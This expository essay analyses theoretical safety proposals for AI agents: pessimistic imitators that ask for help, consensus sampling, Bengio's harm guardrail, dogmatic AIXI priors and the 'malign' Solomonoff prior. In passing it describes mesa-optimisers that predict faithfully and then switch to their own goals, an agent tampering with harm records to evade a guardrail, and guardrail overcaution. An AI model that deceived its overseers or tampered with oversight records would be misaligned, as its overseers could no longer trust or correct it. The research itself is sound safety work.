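Without the KL term, the training algorithm may still provide some restraint. PPO discourages large changes in a single update, and in the teacher experiment the threshold was a change of about 10% in a token's probability. But PPO measures each change against the agent's own previous version, not the base model. A hundred successive increases of 10% would make a sufficiently unlikely token almost 14,000 times as likely. Developers who drop the KL term therefore depend more on a reward that has no shortcuts, such as a test of whether a mathematical answer is correct.

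## An imitator that asks for help

Designers can keep a KL limit but apply it to a different imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it, rather than an average across hypotheses. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help. Cohen and colleagues propose this pessimistic imitator as the base policy for an optimising agent. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the demonstrator.

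### Which hypotheses count as plausible

The pessimistic imitator calculates posterior weights as a Bayesian imitator does, then ranks the hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α admits more hypotheses.

Suppose that three hypotheses about the clerk have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and that α is 0.05.

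| Hypothesis | Weight | Combined weight down to this rank | Ratio | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | Yes |
| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | No |

### The minimum rule

The imitator gives each action a the probability

ν_α(a | h) = min ν(a | h),

where h is the history and the minimum runs over the plausible hypotheses ν. If these hypotheses disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1. The imitator asks for help with the probability that is left over.

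Suppose the clerk can now file a form, return it to the sender or shred it.

| | File | Return | Shred | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Hypothesis C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | |
| Bayesian average | 0.777 | 0.209 | 0.014 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The leading hypothesis rules out shredding, but the Bayesian average still gives it a probability of 1.4%. An agent certain to shred the form would therefore diverge from the Bayesian imitator by only 4.3 nats, while its divergence from the pessimistic imitator would be infinite.

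When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator picks the action and the imitator updates its weights. The imitator does not update on its own actions. If the demonstrator files the form on the first three requests, B's weight falls to about 4% of the combined weight of A and B. B is then no longer plausible, so the imitator follows A and stops asking.

This would be a mistake if B were true. A demonstrator who follows B files three forms in a row 21.6% of the time, so an α of 0.05 protects B poorly.

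### Keeping the true hypothesis in the set

Let μ be the hypothesis that describes the demonstrator correctly, and w(μ) its prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if α is less than δ × w(μ), then μ stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If B's weight of 0.09 were its prior weight, the designers would need an α below 0.0009 to keep B in the set with 99% probability.

The proof follows the inverse of μ's posterior weight:

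1. When the demonstrator takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies μ's weight by μ(a)/ξ(a). It therefore multiplies the inverse weight by ξ(a)/μ(a).
2. The demonstrator takes a with probability μ(a), so the expected value of this factor is the sum of ξ(a) over the actions that μ allows. This sum is at most 1, so the inverse weight never rises on average.
3. A positive quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare it to a share price. If the probability were higher, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at 1/δ times the price.
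4. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, then, μ's weight always stays above δ × w(μ), and so above α. Since all the weights together come to at most 1, any hypothesis with a weight above α is plausible.

The proof assumes that μ is one of the imitator's hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think the imitator would plausibly still avoid bad events if its best approximation to the demonstrator gives those events a low probability, but they have not proved this.

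### Why the KL limit now works

As long as μ is plausible, the minimum rule ensures that ν_α(a | h) is at most μ(a | h) for every action. For any policy π, the log-ratio of π to ν_α is therefore at least as large as the log-ratio of π to μ. Averaging over the actions that π takes gives

KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. There is no such result for a Bayesian imitator.

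The switching hypotheses behind the theorem on unprecedented events may still be plausible, but under the minimum rule they can only lower an action's probability, whereas in a Bayes mixture they add probability to the actions they predict. Suppose a form in Icelandic arrives, and one plausible hypothesis predicts that the clerk will now carry out a planner's scheme. This hypothesis gives filing a probability of zero, and the true hypothesis gives the scheme a probability of zero. Both actions therefore get zero under the minimum rule, so the imitator asks for help, and the demonstrator's answer refutes the switching hypothesis.

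*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that presents the imitator, applies this to mesa-optimisers, which are models inside a learning system that pursue their own goals. A mesa-optimiser could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years and then predict something that serves its goal, but the imitator would ask for help if another plausible model disagreed.

Cohen and colleagues sum up a KL limit relative to a Bayesian imitator as "don't do anything I wouldn't do", but the agent treats an action as forbidden only if it knows that the demonstrator would never take it. They sum up a limit relative to the pessimistic imitator as "don't do anything I mightn't do", which requires the agent to avoid any action that, as far as the agent can tell, the demonstrator might never take. In the example, hypothesis A forbids shredding and hypothesis B allows it, so only the second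 instruction rules it out.

The guarantee also requires the base policy to ignore the agent's actions when it updates its weights. Otherwise the agent could push the true hypothesis out of the set by acting as some other hypothesis predicts. Ignoring these actions would make the penalty for long plans large even with a Bayesian imitator. In the 130-bit example, the penalty for a million planned actions would be about 10 million bits if the imitator never learned to expect them. But the penalty would still be small for a harmful plan that needed only one or two unusual actions.

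An agent that never asks for help can run out of budget even if it behaves normally. In the clerk example, the pessimistic imitator's probabilities for the three actions add up to 0.8, so any agent that always chooses an action itself diverges from the imitator by at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per decision. A budget of 10 nats would cover only 44 decisions. If the plausible hypotheses had no action in common, every policy would have infinite divergence.

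Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and recommend that it ask a demonstrator when it does. Designers can discourage unnecessary refusals by giving a score of zero to any history that ends because the agent declined to act.

### How often the imitator asks

If θ is the probability of asking for help at a given step, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w(μ) + 12),

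where |A| is the number of available actions. Since the total is finite, the probability of asking tends to zero. The number of requests may still be infinite. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop entirely.

The bound becomes enormous if the demonstrator's shortest program is long, because under the universal prior w(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)), and α must be smaller than w(μ). The table assumes ten possible actions and a 99% probability of keeping the true hypothesis.

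| K(μ) | α must be below | Bound on the sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 bits | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10³² |
| 1,000 bits | 10⁻³⁰³ | 3 × 10¹²¹² |

Each step adds at most 1 to the sum, so even for the 10-bit demonstrator, the imitator could ask for help at every step for about 600 times the age of the universe, at one step per second, without exceeding the bound. Each extra bit in the demonstrator's program multiplies the bound by about 16, because the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w(μ). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved.

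Their own simulation went much better. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The travel agent chooses the answers partly at random, with probabilities that suit the client. The imitator considers 531,441 hypotheses about these probabilities, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, its plausible hypotheses gave one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11.

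In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation. No client quit, although clients would leave once the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. If all the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The simulation is an easy case for the imitator because its hypotheses disagree about ordinary recommendations, so a few hundred answers are enough to learn which are wrong. A universal class also contains switching hypotheses, which may not disagree until much later. For every step t, it includes "copy the leading hypothesis until step t, then always file" and "copy the leading hypothesis until step t, then always shred".

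Suppose these programs are 70 bits longer than the leading hypothesis at step one million, and the leading hypothesis has at least half the posterior weight. The two switching hypotheses then each have a weight of at least 2⁻⁷¹, or about 4 × 10⁻²². That weight is far above the α of 10⁻³⁰³ that the designers need for a 1,000-bit demonstrator, so both hypotheses are plausible. Because they have no action in common, the imitator must ask for help. Describing the step number takes so few bits that the same would happen at every step for longer than anyone could run the system. With a universal prior and an α this small, the imitator would never act by itself in practice.

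Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest a way to make the imitator ask for help less often. The demonstrator takes the first N actions, and the designers treat the posterior weights after those actions as the new prior. If the true hypothesis has reached a weight of one half by then, an α just below 0.005 is small enough to keep it in the set with 99% probability. The two switching hypotheses are then no longer plausible, so the imitator can act.

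This does not help if the demonstrator would change behaviour after an event that has not yet happened. The true hypothesis would then itself be a switching hypothesis, and its weight would stay low because simpler hypotheses fit the record just as well. Designers can't calculate that weight because they don't know which hypothesis is true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating it.

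### What the imitator does without an optimiser

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also study the imitator acting alone, with no reward to maximise. They assume the environment reacts to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. As long as the true hypothesis stays plausible, KL(imitator‖demonstrator), the direction of KL divergence that matters for safety, grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3) over the first t steps, so the average per step tends to zero.

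They also prove that events the demonstrator is very unlikely to cause remain unlikely under the imitator. The guarantee is again weak. For the 10-bit demonstrator in the table and a run of 1,000 steps, it constrains only events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−640,000,000). The result is much more useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because the imitator would never cause them either.

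### Attempts at a practical version

Nobody has built a tractable version of the pessimistic imitator for a language model. A computer could run it in principle if its hypotheses were limited to programs that run in time linear in the length of the history, but there would still be far too many programs to check. Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it and hope that industry will make a major effort to approximate it.

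Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. A program that samples hypotheses according to their weights can estimate an average from a few thousand draws. But it would need about 100,000 draws to find a hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻⁵, and the minimum over the set may depend on that hypothesis.

An approach that needs less computation is to train an ensemble of networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives to each action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment in which Menda and colleagues made an imitator more robust by having it defer to the demonstrator when members of an ensemble disagreed, but that system could restart after a failure. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all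 the relevant hypotheses.

The guarantee would hold if just one member never gave an action more probability than the demonstrator does. But networks trained on the same data may all make the same error. If ten networks each gave the silent teacher a probability of 1 in 22,026, the minimum would be the same, and a budget of 10 nats would still allow constant silence.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a related rule to a fixed group of k models. The designers assume that at least s of the models are safe, but don't need to know which. The algorithm works as follows:

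1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
3. If it rejects the answer, it tries again. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the minimum rule applied to whole answers, except that the algorithm returns no answer where the imitator would ask for help.

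Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever the other models do. If two of three models each give an unsafe answer one time in a million, and R is 10, the group gives one at most one time in 100,000. The designers don't have to define which answers are unsafe.

The algorithm was tested on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned one of these pictures, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. It returned no picture for 37% of the prompts at R = 1 and always returned one at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made the picture stand out.

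The main difficulty is that good models may agree too rarely. Two models can give the same advice in different words, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between the models' probabilities may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The algorithm would then almost never answer. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other short answers, such as chemical formulas.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of the algorithm that always answers. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than the original algorithm in its experiments. But its bound on the risk includes the chance that this last step returns an unsafe answer, and the bound is small only if the algorithm rarely reaches this step. If the algorithm accepts an answer in one round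 in a million and R is 10, it reaches the last step 99.999% of the time. Removing the option to give no answer therefore weakens the guarantee in the cases where the models disagree most.

### When help is not at hand

An imitator can ask for help only if someone is available to ask, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that this is worth arranging when mistakes are irreparable. Most algorithms that learn as they act try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is safe only if no single mistake is too severe.

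*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging result than the bound on θ³. Its agent can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Under standard assumptions, the paper proves that the agent's number of requests and its regret (the reward it loses while learning) both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The result covers environments with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. But it assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, whereas Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow the demonstrator and the environment to depend on the whole history.

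A low average number of requests also doesn't ensure that help arrives in time. An office assistant can leave a strange form until morning, but a self-driving car that meets a strange obstacle at speed may crash if it waits for an answer instead of choosing an action. Designers would need a fallback that is safe in every situation where the agent might stop, and the theorems do not provide one.

### Tasks that no demonstrator could do

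Critics object that the proposal stops being useful when people want a machine to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if it depends on steps none of them would have taken. On this view, designers can extend a reward to new situations more easily than a record of normal behaviour.

An agent can stay close to human behaviour and still perform far better than people. If strong chess players find the best move half the time and a game lasts 40 moves, an agent that always plays the best move diverges from them by 0.69 nats per move, or 28 nats per game. The players would make each of these moves half the time, but would play all 40 in only about one game in a trillion.

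But a finite budget rules out any cure that requires an experiment no researcher would ever try, even if the experiment is harmless. The guarantee applies equally to good and bad actions because it depends only on what the demonstrator would do. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation, describing their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and not to the best possible performance.

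Designers can give an agent more freedom by making its reward pessimistic instead. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model against an opponent that draws several answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward model learns to score these answers lower while still predicting the human preferences in its data. On a standard summarisation task, choosing answers with the pessimistic reward raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0% to 39.2%.

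Xu and colleagues also trained a language model on this reward with no KL penalty. It moved far from the data and still performed well, so a policy with a large KL divergence is not necessarily bad. But their theoretical guarantee compares the method only with policies that the data cover, so it gives no protection in the unprecedented situations where the pessimistic imitator would ask for help.

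Bengio and colleagues apply the pessimism to forecasts of harm. Their guardrail uses the same rule for plausibility, but its hypotheses are theories about the world. For each action an agent proposes, the guardrail takes the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Under the same condition on α, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. The agent may therefore do something no person has ever done, as long as the probability of harm is within the limit under every plausible theory. Ebtekar and Cohen also make an agent cautious about the world instead of the demonstrator.

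The guardrail needs data about harm, and an agent might tamper with the records. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm happens and one that predicts when the system records harm. The theories make the same predictions until the recording first fails, so with a small enough α both stay plausible until then. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

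Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions, whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 hidden patterns. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion, which ended the game. With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average. If all the patterns start with equal weights, a 99% guarantee would require an α of about 0.00001, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

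A universal class of theories would make this worse, because it includes theories under which every action becomes harmful at the next step. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour, which would again require a person to be available.

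## Two priors that mislead an agent about its world

A theory that every unfamiliar action ends in disaster can also hold back an agent that has no guardrail. This happens when the agent predicts its world with a universal prior that gives the theory a large weight, and never takes the action that would refute it. It can happen without a demonstrator, because the error is about how the world responds to actions, not which actions a person would take.

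The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes it as an extension of Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses, called environments, are programs that take the actions so far as input and give probabilities for the next observation and reward. AIXI starts with a universal prior over these environments, updates it as it learns, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. The value of every policy is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mixture of environments, written ξ, predicts what AIXI will observe but not what it will do.

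### An environment that punishes disobedience

Leike and Hutter take any policy π that a program can compute and build an environment ν that punishes every departure from it. As long as the agent's actions match π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. From the first action that differs, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which they call "hell". They then mix this environment with the original prior:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

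where ε is a small positive number. Every environment with a positive weight under ξ still has one under ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

Their theorem applies to any history in which the agent has followed π so far. If the expected value under ξ of continuing with π is above ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′.

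Suppose the agent processes forms and π files every one, which earns a value of 0.2. Everything else the agent knows suggests that returning the forms would earn 0.9. With ε = 0.01, the agent compares the two actions as follows.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of filing | Value of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ν | 99.01% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Original mixture ξ | 0.99% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
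| Weighted average | | 0.2 | 0.009 |

The agent files the form. It would do so even if the value of returning under ξ were 1, the maximum, because the average would still be only 0.0099.

### Why obedience never tests the threat

While the agent files forms, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. The punishing environment therefore keeps its share of the weight, as the switching copies do in the imitation theorem, and still has 99% after a million forms.

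The punishing environment predicts a reward of exactly 0 after any departure, so the agent could refute it by departing once and getting back a form with a positive reward. But the agent expects that departing would lose it nearly all its future reward, so it never tries. It may depart only if the reward it expects from obeying falls to about ε, when it has little left to lose.

The dogmatic prior barely harms prediction. On any history that follows π, ξ′ gives (1 + ε)/2 times the probability that ξ gives, so the total extra surprise is less than 1 bit. On any other history, it is at most log₂(2/ε), or 7.6 bits. An agent can therefore lose most of the reward it could have earned because of a change that adds less than 8 bits to a predictor's total surprise.

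### How badly AIXI can do

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy π and any margin of error, some dogmatic prior brings AIXI's value within that margin of π's value in every environment. Discounting makes the rewards after some step too small to matter, and only finitely many histories are possible before that step, so we can choose an ε smaller than the value of π in all of them. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, the result also covers uncomputable policies.

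In their example, a task pays 1 point for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 of a point per bit. An AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior does the same, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

The choice of prior also affects how intelligent we judge the agent to be. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's expected reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different one.

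We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Leike and Hutter add an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. On another measure of this kind, an agent that does nothing has almost the highest score.

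Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, but it does not help. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments, because for any rival there is an environment in which the policy earns more reward than the rival.

One exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state it has left. No mistake is permanent, so this class excludes hell. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in this class if it looks further and further ahead.

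Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with an added exploration rule, approaches the optimal value on average in every computable environment, whichever universal computer defines its prior. But to explore, it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Avoiding untested actions can make an agent miss harmless opportunities, but it can also protect the agent from real traps, and Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately use a milder form of this caution.

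### Whether a natural computer would prevent this

For every computable policy, the usual universal prior also includes both environments that punish an agent for departing from the policy and environments that reward it for doing so. A program that gives a reward of 1 for ever after the departure is about as long as one that punishes it, so the two kinds of environment may roughly balance. The dogmatic prior removes this balance by giving one punishing environment half of the prior weight. Choosing a universal computer on which that environment has a very short program has the same effect.

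Leike and Hutter think that such a computer should count as unnatural, but a test that it fails is hard to find. One proposed test requires short programs that translate in both directions between the computer and a reference computer. They apply this test to the dogmatic prior and to a second bad prior, the indifference prior, which comes from a computer that scrambles the agent's first m actions with m random bits. An AIXI with a lifetime of m steps then believes that its actions make no difference, so every policy is optimal.

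The table leaves out constants that depend only on the reference computer.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad computer on the reference one | Extra bits to run the reference computer on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(π) + K(ε) | about log₂(1/ε) |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference prior needs a million extra bits in the second direction, so the test easily rejects it. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior needs only about 7 extra bits in that direction, and it also needs few in the first if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing". The test also assumes a reference computer, which we have no more reason to trust than the one being tested. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to avoid this in 2010 by letting universal computers simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but found that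 none exists.

Sterkenburg doubts that any computer is privileged. He points out that choosing a computer is equivalent to choosing the weights of the hypotheses, and that for any two of these universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. He suspects that arguments for a "natural" computer are arguments for a particular inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others.

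Sterkenburg also reports Neth's dilemma for supporters of Solomonoff induction. Supporters say that incomputability does little harm because we can use approximations, and that the choice of computer does little harm because predictions converge in the long run. But two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so supporters can't rely on both replies.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the choice should depend on what the predictor's designers already know. They give a universal computer an extra tape that holds all available background information, such as a copy of the web. If the designers have access to a more suitable computer, its code is on the tape, so a short program can find and run it.

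They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting universal predictor by at most the amount of information about the data that its program contains and the tape lacks, plus a constant that depends on the computer. For example, a predictor that already contained next year's sports results would do better, but nobody could write it today.

This is a good answer for a pure predictor, but it does not rule out the dogmatic prior. The theorem limits the total surprise on the data that arrive, and by that standard the dogmatic prior is at most 7.6 bits worse than the original. A difference that small could easily fall within the theorem's constant. An obedient agent also never receives the data that would show what is wrong with its prior.

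### What the choice of computer does to the constant d

The 130-bit example allowed 50 bits for the imitation theorem's constant d, which covers the planner's search procedure and the switch. The total could be much smaller on a different computer.

Suppose programs beginning with 0 run as they would on an ordinary computer. Programs beginning with 1 copy the ordinary mixture's predictions until the event and then predict the planner's actions, with the utility function, the event and the target already built in. Each half has prior weight 1/2. The two halves make identical predictions until the event, so no record of the demonstrator's behaviour before then could reveal what the second half contains.

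When the event happens, the second half still has a weight of 1/2, so the agent now needs at most 1 bit to follow the planner, instead of 130. Even without an optimiser, the imitator would be unsafe, since it would carry out the whole plan at least half the time. Cohen and Hutter's view that pure imitation is probably safe therefore holds only if the computer doesn't favour such plans.

Designers might do the opposite and choose a computer on which any program that searches for good policies takes a million extra bits. The planner would then exceed any realistic budget of bits. But people also plan ahead, so the true description of the demonstrator could become a million bits longer too, and the imitator might need far more data to learn it. Programs that simply switch behavior, such as "copy the demonstrator until the event, then always shred", involve no search, so they would remain short.

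The background tape of Ebtekar and colleagues makes d less arbitrary but does not necessarily make it large. If the tape already holds the code for a planner, a program only has to specify the code's location, which takes about 40 bits if the code is one file among a trillion.

### Reasoners inside a short program

The dogmatic prior is the result of a deliberately bad choice. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary universal prior may be "malign", because some of its short programs could contain reasoners with goals of their own. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument in steps:

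1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules fit in a few bytes but can produce very complicated behaviour.
2. In some of these universes, evolution produces reasoners who spread and gain control of their surroundings.
3. The reasoners work out that their universe is one of the hypotheses in someone else's universal prior. To count as a prediction, the program must read its output from somewhere, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals.
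4. They take control of that cell and use it to send accurate predictions of the other world's data. Their program therefore keeps its posterior weight while less accurate ones lose theirs.
5. When the predictor's user faces an important decision, they send a false prediction that serves their own goals.

Xu gives the example of a user who asks which program to write and run next. The reasoners could answer with a program that brings them into the user's world.

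This is possible because running time carries no penalty, as with the planner in the imitation theorem. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years, including every simulation its inhabitants run, can be shorter than one that describes a single person directly.

To show how a short program can work indirectly, Xu invents a version of the Python programming language in which every character of code must appear ten times. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with that command, which would bypass any safety feature of the new language. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our world might do so by simulating another universe, whose inhabitants could change the prediction.

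### Which program is shorter

The argument depends on comparing two programs that fit the data equally well. The intended program simulates our universe and specifies where in it to find the data, such as the signal from one camera. The rival simulates the reasoners' universe and specifies where to read their output, leaving the reasoners to find the camera.

Xu estimates that a universe with reasoners might take about 16 bytes to specify: 6 for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid and 2 for the place to read the output. He gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He expects a user to have at least a million bytes of information by the time of an important decision, and concludes that specifying the reasoners' universe takes up only a tiny part of the available length.

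This comparison is too favourable to the reasoners. The intended program has to fit the same million bytes of data, so only the difference between the two programs matters, and the reasoners' universe has to save more bits than it takes to specify.

They can save bits because they don't have to cover every possible stream of data. Xu suggests that they would target only the users, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, whose version of the prior favours the reasoners' universe, and only important decisions, perhaps one in 1,000. They might also save bits by considering only planets with decision-makers, while the intended program has to pick out Earth from all planets. The third row in the table is an assumption added here for illustration.

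| What the reasoners can ignore | Share that remains | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a less favourable version of the prior | 1 in 10⁶ to 1 in 10⁹ | 20 to 30 |
| Unimportant decisions | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Planets without decision-makers | 1 in 10²⁴ | 80 |
| Total | | 110 to 120 |

Suppose the two programs are otherwise the same length. If the reasoners' universe takes 80 bits (10 bytes) to specify, their program is 30 to 40 bits shorter than the intended one and has at least a billion times its weight. At Xu's central figure of 128 bits, the intended program is shorter by 8 to 18 bits. At 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), the reasoners' weight is negligible. Without the third row, their program would be longer than the intended one even at 80 bits. Which program is shorter depends on quantities that nobody knows how to measure.

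An honest program might also save the same bits directly. If "an important prediction that someone makes with this prior" has a short description, a program could search for such predictions and report them truthfully. If this description takes 100 bits and the reasoners' universe takes 128, the honest program has about 270 million (2²⁸) times the weight of the reasoners' program. Christiano's supporters must therefore argue that the simplest way to pick out important predictions involves someone who wants to influence them.

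### Whether the reasoners could and would do it

Some critics object that the reasoners may not be able to control the outputs of their universe that are easiest to describe, because these may start at the beginning of time, long before any reasoners exist, or change too fast. Xu replies that the intended program also has to start reading at a late and specific moment, and that large numbers can have short descriptions. If one output changes too fast, the reasoners can use the simplest one they can control.

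Simulating other universes in enough detail may also take too much computation. The prior does not depend on running time, but the reasoners have other uses for their computers. Xu thinks the simulations could still be worthwhile, since one large effort might give the reasoners influence over many universes.

The influence of groups of reasoners with different goals might also cancel out. Xu replies that a few bits of extra simplicity could give one universe most of the influence over a given decision. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1% and still expect a hundredth of the benefit.

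A more basic objection is that the universal prior is incomputable. The reasoners live inside a program, so they cannot calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but that approximation would probably favour fast programs and so give little weight to one that has to simulate a whole universe before it can make a prediction. On this view, the reasoners can influence only the exact prior, and they can't foresee how anyone would use it.

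Defenders reply that the reasoners need only a rough understanding of the prior, just as an expert on a government panel can guess which signals will win the government's trust without simulating the government. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that predicting how someone will use the prior takes much less computation than using it, and nobody has shown how much less.

Other critics consider the scenario too vague to assess because it doesn't specify how a user in an otherwise ordinary universe gets access to an incomputable prior. If the user has only an approximation, the conclusion depends on which approximation it is and on how many other civilisations expect anyone to use it.

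One sceptic later changed his mind in part. He had thought that a universal predictor reasons correctly, so if it gives significant weight to the possibility of a simulation, we should too. He later realised that Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust. The intended program must therefore use bits to specify a machine that makes decisions, although anyone using the predictor already knows that the data come from one. The reasoners can leave out much of this information because they care only about decisions. He still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

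The learning guarantee gives only limited protection. If the intended program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee still allows the predictor to assign the true outcome a probability of only 0.1% about 100 times, and one such error may do lasting harm if the decision is irreversible. An agent also can't just choose to distrust the reasoners' predictions, because they look like its ordinary beliefs about the world, and any suspicion would have to come from the same prior.

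### Switching without a hostile prior or an intention

Another objection to the malign prior also applies to the switching hypothesis. A program that predicts correctly and then deviates should be longer than one that never deviates, because it has to describe the change. Xu replies that the reasoners' program contains no such description, because the deviation follows from their plans, just as their accurate predictions did.

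The imitation theorem holds even if this objection is correct. Its switching hypotheses include the extra instructions, which make them up to 130 bits longer in the example. But they only need to keep some of the weight, whereas the reasoners' program has to compete with the intended one.

This difference comes from how each agent uses its predictor. AIXI averages values between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with posterior weight w can change its estimate for any action by at most w. A one-in-a-million weight on a threat of hell would stop the agent from returning forms only if the two actions were almost equally good. In the form-filing example, the punishing environment needs a weight of more than 7/9, or about 78%, to keep the agent obedient. The reasoners also need a substantial share of the posterior weight to change the agent's choice, unless the actions are close in value.

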